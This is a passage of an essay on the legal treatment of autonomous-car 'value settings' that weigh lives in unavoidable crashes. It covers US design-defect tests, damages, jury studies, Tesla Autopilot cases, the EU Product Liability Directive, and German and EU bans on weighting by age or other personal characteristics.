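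This is a problem for a manufacturer that favours its customers. Suppose a car can stay in its lane, with a 0.30 chance of killing a pedestrian, or steer into a barrier, with a 0.20 chance of killing its passenger. If the car weights both lives equally, it steers into the barrier. If it counts the passenger's life double, the weighted risk of hitting the barrier rises to 0.40, so the car stays in its lane and expected deaths increase by 0.10. The pedestrian's family can propose equal weights as the alternative design and make the same argument as the older adult's family.

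The manufacturer may point out that the change would be worse for its customer, and a California jury may consider a drawback to the consumer as one factor. But there seems to be little reason for the jury to count that drawback twice. *Why Autonomous Cars Aren't Hit by the Trolley Problem* (Murphy and Rubenstein, 2016) argues that the risk-utility test does not distinguish between the safety of occupants and that of the general public, so manufacturers are less likely to be liable if their cars value both equally.

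Lawyers for a pedestrian could cite the simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues, which include something close to an alternative design, a planner that lowered other road users' risk by minimising the average risk instead of the car's own. An expert would have to repeat the simulations with the defendant's planner. The results are also percentage changes from different starting points, so the jury would need to know how large the original risks were.

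### One crash or the whole fleet

A manufacturer sued over a pedestrian's death will want the jury to consider its overall safety record if its cars kill far fewer people than human drivers do. Marchant and Bazzi think this argument will usually fail. They compare it with General Motors' defence of its pickup trucks, whose fuel tanks sat on the sides. The company argued that these trucks were somewhat worse in side collisions but safer overall than trucks with tanks at the rear. Juries concentrated on side collisions anyway, and one awarded $101 million in punitive damages.

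Marchant and Bazzi also expect courts to compare an autonomous car mainly with other autonomous cars. They discuss the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed an unlit Arizona road at night. A human driver would probably have hit her too. But the car's laser sensors reportedly detected her six seconds before the crash, which was enough time to stop, and Uber had disabled the automatic braking. Uber settled with her relatives, so no jury decided whether to compare the car with a human driver or with the same car with automatic braking enabled.

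Some American tort scholars would instead treat the whole fleet as one driver, because a single operating system drives every car in it. They would judge the design on the fleet's overall performance, whatever happened in a particular crash. The manufacturer would meet its duty to program the system safely if testing before sale showed the fleet to be at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. It would also have to warn buyers about the remaining risk, for instance by disclosing what the car costs to insure.

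Under this approach, the weight of 1.5 would probably never come up, because it hardly affects the fleet's overall record. The proposal still allows a negligence claim against a manufacturer that fails to treat consumers and bystanders equally, which would cover the double weight on the passenger. But the child and the older adult are both bystanders, so the claim wouldn't help either family.

Marchant and Bazzi's view is more convincing as a prediction of what juries will do, since it rests on actual verdicts. But it is less damaging to value settings than it first appears. General Motors wanted credit for people its trucks had saved in other crashes, whereas a car that swerves away from a child has saved someone in the same crash. Even a jury that considers only that crash would have to think about the child. Jurors will find it harder to consider the risks as they stood beforehand, because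 by the time of the trial the older adult, who had a 0.40 chance of dying, is dead and the child is alive.

In *Autonomous vehicles, trolley problems, and the law*, Wu (2020) considers a car that steers away from a large group and into one person. Counting deaths strongly favours that design, and Wu accepts that product liability law in some states may allow it. But he believes the manufacturer could be liable to the person hit. He examines three traditional defences (necessity, self-defence, and the leeway that courts give to people who act in a sudden emergency) and finds that none would protect the manufacturer. In his view, only special legislation or regulation would. Until such rules exist, the setting with the least legal risk is one that avoids as many collisions as possible.

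Marchant and Bazzi are slightly more hopeful, suggesting that a manufacturer may be able to plead excuse if its car deliberately hit one thing to avoid a more devastating crash. They add that the inquiry would depend on the trade-offs the manufacturer had programmed and the ethical principles behind them, all of which a plaintiff's lawyer could second-guess. The defence might work for Wu's car, but it fits the age-weighted car, which took the manoeuvre with more expected deaths, only if the court has already accepted life-years as the measure of harm.

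*Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a way to avoid the weighing. The car owes a duty of care to every road user. If someone runs in front of it, it must do everything physically possible to avoid hitting them without involving anyone else in the collision. In the running example, such a car would brake in its lane without evaluating whether to steer towards the older adult.

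This gives the same result as equal weights, but only because swerving was the more dangerous option. If the risk to the older adult were 0.10 instead of 0.40, an equal-weight car would swerve, while a car following the duty of care would stay on course, with a 0.30 risk of killing the child. The child's family could then argue that equal weights were an alternative design that would have cut expected deaths by two-thirds. Wu's analysis suggests that a manufacturer might still prefer the duty of care because its car would never kill someone who was in no danger until the car turned.

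### Proving a weight that nobody wrote

The example has so far assumed that the family knows the weight was 1.5. Their lawyers can demand the file if engineers wrote the number down, but no file contains it if the planner learned from recorded driving or simulation. A system without a written rule can still favour one person over another. Murphy and Rubenstein see no reason to worry about such dilemmas in learning systems, because the programmers can't insert a rule about whom to hit. Yet they also describe an order of priority in Google's car, which avoided pedestrians and cyclists first, then other vehicles, then fixed objects.

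Marchant and Bazzi explain that, under the Restatement, a jury may infer a defect from an accident of a kind that ordinarily results from one, even if nobody can find the fault. If an autonomous car runs a red light, the family doesn't need to identify the faulty part. This inference is much less useful for a value setting, because a death in an unavoidable-harm situation doesn't suggest that anything was wrong with the car. A lane violation may help the older adult's family, but the manufacturer will answer that there was a child in the lane.

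The planner's behaviour in simulation is better evidence, because a tester can measure the weight there without reading the code. Marchant and Bazzi suggest in a footnote that proving a specification was bad may be cheaper than proving that software fails to do what its designers specified, because a bad specification shows in the car's behaviour. A value setting is a good example, since the family doesn't have to explain how the neural network produced the 1.5. The family does need access to the planner, a realistic simulator and an expert, which will cost too much for all but the most serious injuries.

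State law determines which side the remaining uncertainty hurts, so a manufacturer could win in one state and lose in another over the same planner. Where section 2(b) applies, the family must prove the defect, so a planner that nobody can interpret tends to help the manufacturer. In California, the family only has to show that the design caused the death. The manufacturer must then justify the design, which is difficult if its own engineers can't say what the weight is.

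Learning also raises the cost of the alternative. Engineers can easily replace a written 1.5 with 1.0. To change a learned weight, they may have to retrain the planner and test it again, and the new version may follow cyclists more closely or brake later for reasons unrelated to age. B is then no longer close to zero, though it could still be small compared with a death, and a manufacturer might avoid retraining by adding a separate check that corrects the choice in rare cases. But the family would need evidence that the corrected planner is as safe as the old one in all other situations.

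A competitor's planner may be the most persuasive alternative design, because it already exists. Marchant and Bazzi recall the lawsuits over Toyotas that accelerated without warning, in which the plaintiffs pointed out that other manufacturers had installed a system that let the brakes override the accelerator. If an expert runs a rival's car through the same scene and it stays in its lane, the jury has a working example. But the rival must have had the feature by the time the defendant designed its car.

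### The EU's new directive

European families will find it easier to prove their claims. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which replaces one from 1985, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). It took effect at EU level in December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*).

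A product is defective under the directive if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect, or that EU or national law requires. The first half comes from the 1985 directive and sounds like the consumer expectations test. But because it refers to what a person is "entitled" to expect, the court decides how much safety the public at large has a right to, which may be more or less than people actually expect. A manufacturer therefore couldn't defend a weight of 1.5 merely by showing that most people would save the child.

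The court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design and its foreseeable use. There is no formula like B < P × L, and the family doesn't have to propose an alternative design. But the existence of a better product is not enough by itself to make this one defective, so a rival's planner would carry less weight than in an American court. Like the American tests, the directive doesn't settle the choice between lives and life-years.

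Two of its provisions apply closely to learned planners. Software counts as a product, whether it comes inside a car or separately. A court must also consider, among other circumstances, the effect of a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after the sale. Suppose a car leaves the factory with a child weight of 1.0, and an update based on new driving data changes it to 1.5. If the manufacturer controlled the updates, it can't avoid liability by arguing that the car wasn't defective when it was sold.

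The directive changes the rules of proof more than the definition of a defect. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, describes courts' new power to order disclosure of evidence. Once a family has presented enough facts to make its claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence and, where appropriate, to present it in a form that people can easily understand. This may mean compiling material instead of delivering documents as they are. For a learned planner, existing simulation results would be an obvious thing to request. It is less clear whether a court could make the manufacturer run new simulations to find the weight.

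The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. A further presumption, which seems especially suited to learned systems, applies when technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult for the family to prove a defect or its link to the harm, and the family shows that the defect or the link is at least likely. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* notes that the manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

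These presumptions are most useful for establishing facts. They could help a family that can't prove what weight the planner had learned, or that the weight made the car swerve. They are less useful once everyone agrees that the weight was 1.5, because the remaining dispute is about how much safety an older pedestrian is entitled to expect from a car swerving to avoid a child, and disclosed evidence can't settle that.

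By Reed Smith's count in August 2026, a few months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had adopted their national laws. Twelve other states had drafts, and those of Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were in parliament and likely to be adopted in the autumn. Seven more, including France and Austria, had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

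If a state misses the deadline, a family suing a manufacturer there would have to rely mainly on the existing rules, because a directive generally doesn't give one private party rights against another until national law implements it. The courts must interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as they can. The new rules cover only products that come onto the market after 8 December 2026, so cars sold earlier stay under the old ones.

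National laws may differ even once they are in place. Member states generally may not be stricter or more lenient than the directive, but Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals describe the "excessive difficulties" threshold in less demanding terms. If those versions become law, a family in Stockholm could get the presumption of a defect on evidence that would not be enough in Budapest.

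## How damages, judges and juries push designers

A design-defect test decides whether a manufacturer has to pay for a death, and the amount depends partly on who died. This matters more to makers of self-driving cars than to ordinary carmakers, because when a person drives badly, the victim usually claims against that person. When software drives, more of the remaining crashes lead to product liability claims. Smith (2017), in *Automated Driving and Product Liability*, expects the industry to bear a larger share of smaller total crash costs. The company that sets the weights would then also pay for their results.

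### What a death costs

In a wrongful-death case, the victim's relatives seek compensation for their own losses. California lets them recover for the money the victim would have given them, the value of the victim's household work, and the loss of love and companionship. Juries there count financial support over the victim's remaining life expectancy or the relative's, whichever is shorter. New York has long limited relatives to financial losses, so the parents of a young child who is killed may recover very little.

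Suppose a manufacturer programs its planner to minimise what it expects to pay:

expected payout = probability of death × damages for that victim

The damages are now used as the weight. The awards below are invented, but the probabilities of death come from the running example, 0.30 for the child and 0.40 for the older adult.

| Older adult | Losses that count | Award for the child | Award for the older adult | Expected payout if the car stays | Expected payout if it swerves | Implied weight on the child | What the car does |
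|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired, no dependants | money and companionship | $6m | $2m | $1.8m | $0.8m | 3.0 | swerves |
| Working, supports a spouse | money and companionship | $6m | $5m | $1.8m | $2.0m | 1.2 | stays |
| Working, supports a spouse | money only | $0.5m | $2m | $0.15m | $0.8m | 0.25 | stays |

The child is the same in every row. Giving the older adult a job and a dependent spouse lowers the child's weight from 3.0 to 1.2, and moving the crash to a state that counts only financial losses lowers it to 0.25. At that weight, the car would stay in its lane even if staying were almost four times as likely to kill the child as swerving would be to kill the older adult.

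No public evidence shows that any manufacturer has built such a planner. A car can't detect a stranger's salary, but it can estimate age, recognise an expensive car and tell which neighbourhood it is in. Damages can also influence a design without anyone programming the car to consider them. A company reviewing its claims will probably start with the crashes that cost it most, so its engineers may spend more time protecting people whose deaths would lead to larger payouts.

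### Laws that narrow the gap

Since 2020, California has barred courts from reducing awards for lost earnings because of the victim's race, ethnicity or gender. Defendants' economists had often used tables that projected lower earnings for women and for some ethnic groups. Suppose such tables put a boy's lost earnings at $2.5 million and a girl's at $1.8 million. If the boy is in the lane and the girl is beside it, with the same chances of death as before, the expected payout is $750,000 for staying in the lane and $720,000 for swerving. A car designed to minimise payouts would swerve into the girl, although swerving is more dangerous. The California law bars the gender-based reduction that produces this result.

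A few judges have reached similar results without a statute. In 2015 Jack Weinstein, a federal judge in New York, refused to let a defendant use ethnic statistics to lower the projected earnings of a child with lead poisoning.

The California law doesn't mention age, which would be hard to add. Lost earnings are roughly yearly income multiplied by the working years left, so a calculation that ignored age would no longer measure what the family lost. Under the law, a jury can also still consider the victim's actual job and health. A car designed to minimise payouts in California would therefore still give less weight to a retired person than to a working parent.

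### The Pinto memo

Using expected payouts as weights would badly hurt a company's case if a jury found evidence of it in the company's files. The usual warning is the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. MacCoun's *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* gives the common account, in which Ford used a cost-benefit analysis to decide against an $11 safety change to each Pinto.

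The $11 figure does appear in the famous memo, which two Ford employees wrote in 1973. They estimated that the change would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 burned vehicles. At $200,000 per death, $67,000 per injury and $700 per vehicle, the benefit came to about $49.5 million. Changing 12.5 million vehicles at $11 each would cost $137.5 million.

The memo was about fuel leaks when vehicles roll over, not the Pinto's tank. Ford prepared it for the federal safety regulator, which was considering a rule on such leaks. The 12.5 million vehicles were cars and light trucks from the whole American market, and the $200,000 came from the regulator's estimate of what a death costs society.

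The jury in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, the best-known Pinto case, never saw this memo because the judge excluded it. Richard Grimshaw was 13 when the Pinto he was riding in stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The fire burned him severely and killed the driver, Lily Gray. The jury did see Ford's estimates of what improvements to the tank would cost, and a company report recommending that Ford save $20.9 million by delaying fuel tank protection. It awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which punish the defendant and come on top of compensation for the victim. The judge cut this to $3.5 million, and a California appeals court upheld the reduced award in 1981, condemning Ford for balancing lives against profits. The popular story is wrong about the document, but Ford did lose partly because it had calculated the cost of safety improvements and then delayed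 them.

Smith, who calls the attention given to runaway trolleys unfortunate, paired them with the Pinto in another 2017 article, *The Trolley and the Pinto*, on cost-benefit analysis in automated driving. The pairing is useful because designers must set a planner's trade-offs in advance. Google's patent, for example, assigns a penalty fifty times as large to interfering with a right turn as to possibly hitting a pedestrian. A plaintiff's lawyer would probably show the jury that ratio without the probabilities used to calculate it.

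Unlike Ford's calculation, a child weight of 1.5 doesn't save the manufacturer money, which helps its case. Weights based on expected payouts do save money, and a double weight on the passenger may help sell cars, so both are much closer to what the court condemned in *Grimshaw*.

### Jurors and cost-benefit analysis

Jurors may penalise a manufacturer for comparing risks and costs, even though the risk-utility test relies on the same comparison. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested this on almost 500 people eligible for jury service. Each considered a car accident, and the versions differed in whether the company had analysed the risk and how. Participants awarded punitive damages more often against companies that had systematically weighed risk against cost, even when the analysis was sound.

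A stranger result was that companies received larger penalties when they followed government practice and used a higher value for a life in their analysis. *Corporate Risk Analysis* attributes this to anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. This gives companies an incentive to use a lower value, which can make their products less safe. Suppose a safety feature costs $2 million for each life it saves. A company that values a life at $1 million leaves it out, while one that values a life at $5 million includes it. The second company makes the safer car, but if someone sues over a different risk it chose not to remove, the jury may award more because it saw the $5 million figure.

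In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors after passengers in a Chevrolet Malibu suffered severe burns. Viscusi says the jury did so partly because the company had explicitly compared fire risks with the cost of design changes. A judge later reduced the punitive damages to about $1.1 billion.

MacCoun finds the experimental result unsurprising, given the anger at Ford. Other researchers have been more critical of this line of work. Lempert argues in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* that a related study by Viscusi and Reid Hastie failed to make the case for changing the jury's role. Participants who consider a short scenario also don't hear weeks of testimony or deliberate with eleven other jurors. Viscusi found in *Punitive Damages* that the size of mock jurors' awards depended on how the company's economic analysis was presented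 at trial.

These experiments tested trade-offs between safety and money. Jurors might be gentler with a weight that only trades one person's safety for another's, or they might dislike it more because it ranks people. The results suggest why a manufacturer's lawyers might prefer a planner that learns its weights, because the weights then don't appear in any document. But if engineers test the planner and find a child weight of 1.5, a jury may use their test report to punish the company, just as it could use a memo. If they don't test it, the company may be unable to justify its design to a California jury.

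### How judges treat a self-driving taxi

Judges can correct a jury, as they did when they reduced the awards against Ford and General Motors. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that state judges made fewer mistakes than jurors about risk and damages and were less inclined to demand zero risk. Judges may still be biased about self-driving cars.

Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, gave written cases to 967 judges at conferences, mostly American trial judges and some Canadians. In every case, glare from a mirrored building caused a taxi to hit a pedestrian. Half the judges in each study were supposed to read about a human driver and half about a fully self-driving taxi from the same company. The judges also read that the two kinds of taxi had similar accident rates.

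In the first study, 531 judges in Minnesota, Texas and Ohio divided the fault between the taxi and the pedestrian, who was jaywalking and had glanced at her phone. In the second study, 436 judges read that the pedestrian was in a crosswalk and the taxi company was fully liable, so they only had to set damages for pain and suffering.

| | Self-driving taxi | Human-driven taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of fault | 52% | 43% |
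| Judges who put at least half the fault on the taxi | 67% | 51% |
| Average award | $330,000 | $256,000 |
| Median award | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Judges who awarded nothing | 6% | 13% |

The difference in fault could be reasonable. A human can cause a crash through a moment of inattention, whereas a software failure may mean that engineers didn't test the car properly. The difference in awards is harder to defend because the injuries were identical. Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that judges may have let blame affect compensation. The average award was 29% higher for the self-driving taxi, but a few very large awards influenced both averages, and the medians were the same. More than a fifth of the judges in the second study gave no figure. The overall difference was still statistically significant after an adjustment for the skewed awards and the different groups of judges.

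A 29% surcharge on every award wouldn't change how a planner that minimises payouts chooses between two blameless victims, because it raises both payouts by the same proportion. But it would make the planner accept longer delays to avoid a collision.

The division of fault could change whom the car endangers. In all three states in the first study, a pedestrian who is more to blame than the taxi recovers no damages. If her losses are $1 million and the taxi is 52% at fault, the company pays $520,000. If the taxi is 49% at fault, the company pays nothing, and a planner that minimised payouts would give her no weight. Geisslinger and colleagues gave rule-breakers less weight but deliberately kept it above zero. The judges' harsher treatment of self-driving taxis weakens this incentive somewhat, since it lets more jaywalkers recover damages.

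### Benavides v. Tesla

The most important American verdict so far involves a car that a human was supposed to supervise. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

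Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that Judge Beth Bloom's pre-trial ruling allowed two design-defect theories, that drivers could turn on Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and that it did too little to make them pay attention. McGee's car had temporarily disabled Autopilot for inattention 23 times in three months, including once on the day of the crash, but he could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists a third missing feature, automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

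In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The jury awarded $59 million to Benavides Leon's parents for their pain and suffering and $70 million to Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla's share of that $129 million was about $43 million, and Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports a further $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

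The two compensation awards are a real example of prices that differ by victim, because the jury awarded more for Angulo's injuries than for the parents' loss of their daughter. If those figures were typical, killing someone would be about 16% cheaper than severely injuring them for a planner designed to minimise payouts. One verdict can't show that the figures are typical, but an injury can easily cost a defendant more than a death because a survivor can claim for decades of pain and medical care.

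None of the three missing features is a value setting, though automatic braking comes closest. The Chamber's brief argues that a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane will sometimes brake when there is no hazard, and the car behind may hit it. How readily the car should brake therefore depends partly on how injuries to people at the roadside are weighed against injuries to people in the following car. But the dispute was about whether the Model S should have had the feature, and the jury didn't have to decide how to weigh those injuries.

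Bloom allowed punitive damages, ruling before the trial that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had recklessly disregarded human life to develop its product and maximise profit (quoted in Fortune). The evidence included Elon Musk's claims about Autopilot's safety. On that reasoning, a manufacturer that gave older people less weight but advertised its cars as protecting everyone equally might be in more legal trouble for the advertising than for the weighting.

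Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it (Carrier Management (2026)). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia support the company and want the court to overturn the judgment, or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $172 million. Tesla says a pre-trial agreement already sets that limit. The plaintiffs say the agreement allows three times all the compensation, including McGee's share, which would leave the full award in place (Michigan Public (2025)). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and no ruling has been reported.

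### Settlements in 2026

In 2023, Tesla won two California trials over Autopilot crashes (Insurance Journal, *Tesla Settles Another Fatal Crash Lawsuit Ahead of Jury Trial*, 2025). Since the Florida verdict, it has settled several cases before trial.

One of these concerned Johna Story, a 71-year-old who got out of her car on an Arizona highway in 2023 to direct traffic around a crash. A Tesla using Full Self-Driving, a more capable system that still requires supervision, hit and killed her in blinding sun. TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* calls this the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation. News of the settlement came out in June 2026 without the terms.

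In September, Tesla settled with the family of Genesis Mendoza Martinez, who died when his Model S hit a parked fire truck in California with Autopilot on. The settlement came less than two months before the trial, and its terms are secret too. Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* reports that the judge had allowed the family to argue that the name "Autopilot" was itself misleading.

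Keeping payouts secret makes it harder to detect weights based on them. Tesla knows what it paid for the death of a 71-year-old pedestrian, but the amount is not public, so regulators and other families cannot compare it with how Tesla's cars behave.

No court appears to have ruled on a value setting yet. The Tesla cases are about cars that failed to notice or stop for a hazard, drivers who weren't watching, and claims that overstated the system's abilities. For a court to rule on a value setting, a car would have to detect two people in time and steer towards one of them because of a weight in its software. Such crashes will be rare, and a manufacturer that expects jurors to react as they did in Viscusi's experiments will have a strong reason to settle before trial.

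## The German and EU ban on weighing personal characteristics

German and EU law already forbids value settings that would make a car in an unavoidable-harm situation count one person's life for more than another's because of personal characteristics such as age. The ban goes back to twenty rules that the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) wrote for the German transport minister. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired the 14-member commission, which included lawyers, philosophers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen.

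### Rules 7, 8 and 9

Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. The members saw that this could backfire, for instance if a car avoided a person by hitting a road tanker that then spilled its oil. They adopted the rule anyway because software can already follow it and it should work in most cases.

Rule 8 states that nobody can program a choice between one life and another in a way that is ethically beyond question, because too much depends on the situation. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully but isn't necessarily culpable, since a court can consider the circumstances afterwards. This leniency doesn't easily extend to a programmer, who decides in advance.

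Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, and physical or mental constitution). It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another. Under the rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", and people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who don't.

The first part rules out the child weight of 1.5 in the running example. The second and third parts are harder to combine, because a program that reduces the number of injuries will sometimes hit one person to spare two.

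### The hijacked aircraft

The prohibition on offsetting draws on a terrorism case. In January 2003, an armed man hijacked a small aircraft and threatened to crash it into a Frankfurt skyscraper. Two years later, Germany passed a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a plane if someone was about to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop it. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down this power in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006).

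The court struck down the law partly because the constitution did not let the federal government use military weapons to shoot down a hijacked plane, and partly because the law violated human dignity. Passengers and crew on a hijacked plane can do nothing to escape, and the court held that killing them to save people on the ground treats them as mere objects. It rejected supporters' argument that the passengers were doomed anyway, because life and dignity have the same protection however long a person has left to live, and because officials on the ground could rarely be sure the passengers were doomed. The state must also protect the people on the ground, but it may use only constitutional means to do so. The court did not find that shooting down a plane with only the attackers on board would violate their dignity, since they are responsible for the danger and can end it.

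This reasoning weakens the life-years defence, which weighs the child's 70 remaining years against the older adult's 12. A German law that allowed cars to make that comparison would conflict with the court's view that remaining lifespan doesn't affect a person's protection. The judgment concerned killing by the state, so it doesn't directly bind a carmaker, but the Ethics Commission said lawmakers should follow it.

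### What the members could not agree on

The same report argues that cars differ from the hijacked plane because a programmer works with probabilities and doesn't know who the victims will be. Minimising the number of victims could therefore be in everyone's interest, provided it reduces every road user's risk equally. The report compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand but lowers the overall risk of infection.

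Suppose a car's brakes fail and it must hit either a group of three people or one person, killing everyone it hits. Each is equally likely to be in its path. If the car always stays on course, each of the four people has a 50% chance of dying. If it always hits the smaller number, a person who doesn't know which of the four they will be has only a 25% chance. But the risk for a person who always travels alone rises from 50% to 100%. Real traffic includes both people who could be in either position and people who always travel alone, so a rule that minimises victims could lower the average risk without reducing everyone's risk equally.

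The members then refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. They allowed that the answer might differ if several lives are already in immediate danger, because it then seems reasonable to choose the course in which the fewest people die. They said they had not reached a consensus and recommended further study.

Their possible exception is hard to reconcile with the aircraft judgment, because the plane's passengers were also already in immediate danger. The best distinction may be that a car with failed brakes is about to kill someone whatever its software does, while the air force would not have killed anyone if it had held its fire.

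### Section 1e and the Mercedes rule

In July 2021 Germany made some of these rules binding law. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires a vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions.

| Clause | Requirement | Effect on the planner |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Avoid and reduce harm | It must try to prevent the crash, or make it less severe |
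| (b) | If some harm is unavoidable, consider the importance of what is at stake and put human life first | It hits a parked car instead of a person |
| (c) | If harm to one human life or another is unavoidable, apply no further weighting based on personal characteristics | It cannot weight the child at 1.5 |

Without the age weight, the car in the running example stays in its lane. Clause (c) also allows methods other than a calculation with equal weights. A car could always brake in a straight line, or choose at random, because neither method uses personal characteristics.

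Unlike Rule 9, the clause doesn't list any characteristics, but it clearly covers age and sex. The discount that Geisslinger and colleagues applied to people who cause a danger is probably legal, because it depends on what a person did. The aircraft judgment also treats people differently if they are responsible for the threat. But a jaywalker is very different from a hijacker, and a car can misidentify who broke the rules.

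The act leaves out both the prohibition on offsetting victims and the statement that reducing their number may be justifiable. A manufacturer may therefore program its cars to save the larger group, but doesn't have to.

A decree of June 2022 added the "Mercedes rule", which applies when a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering people outside. It forbids the car to treat protecting the people outside as less important than protecting its occupants. The rule responded to a Mercedes representative's statement that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants' safety ahead of other people's, such as pedestrians'.

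The decree therefore rules out the double weight on a passenger that makes a car endanger a pedestrian instead of steering into a barrier.

The decree restricts manufacturers from favouring a car's occupants, but it doesn't stop them from giving extra weight to people outside the car. The Ethics Commission was more worried about occupants. It imagined a car on a hillside road that must either drive over a cliff or head towards children playing in its path. A human driver could choose to accept death, but in an automated car a programmer would have made that choice. The Commission concluded that nobody may require a car's user to sacrifice their own life, although it repeated that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who don't. These principles give no clear answer for a passenger who is merely riding in a robotaxi.

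### The EU regulation

In August 2022 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) set similar conditions for type approval across the EU. It covers fully automated vehicles that serve a fixed area, drive a fixed route between two hubs, or park themselves. Three points in Annex II, which lists the performance requirements, affect value settings:

- Point 2.1.1.1 applies when there is an "unavoidable alternative risk to human life". The system must not provide for any weighting based on people's personal characteristics.
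- Point 2.1.1.2 forbids the system to subordinate the protection of people outside the vehicle to that of people inside.
- Point 2.1.2 says that the strategy for avoiding or mitigating a collision should take the vulnerability of road users into account.

The first two closely follow German law. The third is puzzling, because personal characteristics often make people vulnerable. Older pedestrians are frailer, and small children are more likely to run into the road. The regulation defines 35 terms, but not "vulnerability" or "personal characteristics".

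One way to reconcile the points is to separate the terms in the planner's basic sum. A person's vulnerability affects the probability of a collision and the severity of the harm, while the ban concerns the weight the planner gives each person. On this reading, a manufacturer can check any manoeuvre by asking whether the car would still choose it if it gave everybody a weight of 1.

### A child, a wheelchair user and an older adult

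A car that slows down near a child passes this check easily. The child may run into the road, and a lower speed reduces both the chance of a collision and the harm it would do. Slowing down usually delays the car by only a few seconds, so it is worthwhile even if the car gives the child no extra weight. The ban isn't relevant because the car isn't choosing between two lives. The European Commission's regulation requires cars to anticipate vulnerable road users in this way, including those hidden from view.

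Leaving a wider gap for a wheelchair user is usually just as simple. The regulation lists wheelchair users among the people a system may need to detect, and it requires the system to keep an appropriate distance from other road users. Someone in a wheelchair may be unable to step out of the way, which is a good reason to leave more room.

The case is harder if the extra room brings the car closer to an oncoming cyclist. The figures below are invented and show expected deaths per hundred million passes.

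| | Wheelchair user | Cyclist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal gap | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Wider gap, broad road | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wider gap, narrow road | 3 | 3 | 6 |

On the broad road, a car that weighted everyone equally would choose the wider gap because it saves lives. On the narrow road, the wider gap prevents one wheelchair user's death for every two cyclists' deaths it causes, so the car would choose it only if a wheelchair user counted for more than twice as much as a cyclist. That would mean weighting people by physical condition. In practice, the car could normally wait behind the wheelchair user until the cyclist had passed. The risk would then be avoidable, and the ban wouldn't apply.

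A rule that mentions wheelchair users needs tests that include them. In its comments on the draft regulation, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) complained that the compliance tests did not systematically cover them.

In the running example, the car's choice depends on whether it may use age to predict harm. Suppose the older adult's 0.40 chance of death is partly due to frailty, and a younger adult in the same place would have a 0.20 chance. A car that ignored age would use 0.20 for either adult, compare it with the child's 0.30, and swerve. This has the same effect as giving the older adult's life half the weight of the child's. A car that considered frailty but gave both lives equal weight would compare 0.40 with 0.30 and stay in its lane.

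The EU text seems to allow this use of age, since it forbids only "weighting" and calls for attention to vulnerability. Rule 9 is stricter because it prohibits any distinction based on personal features, but it isn't binding law.

Allowing age as a predictor of injury steers the car towards younger adults, because they are more likely to survive. A manufacturer could also hide a preference for children by exaggerating how badly a crash would injure them, although an approval authority could check those estimates against crash records. The Geisslinger planner avoids both problems by leaving age out, but it can't account for frailty.

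Giving extra weight to pedestrians and cyclists probably isn't based on a personal characteristic, because they can change class by getting into a car. Point 2.1.2 could be read as encouraging it. Wheelchair users can't change class in the same way, so the same extra weight could be legal for cyclists and illegal for wheelchair users, even though both are vulnerable for similar physical reasons.

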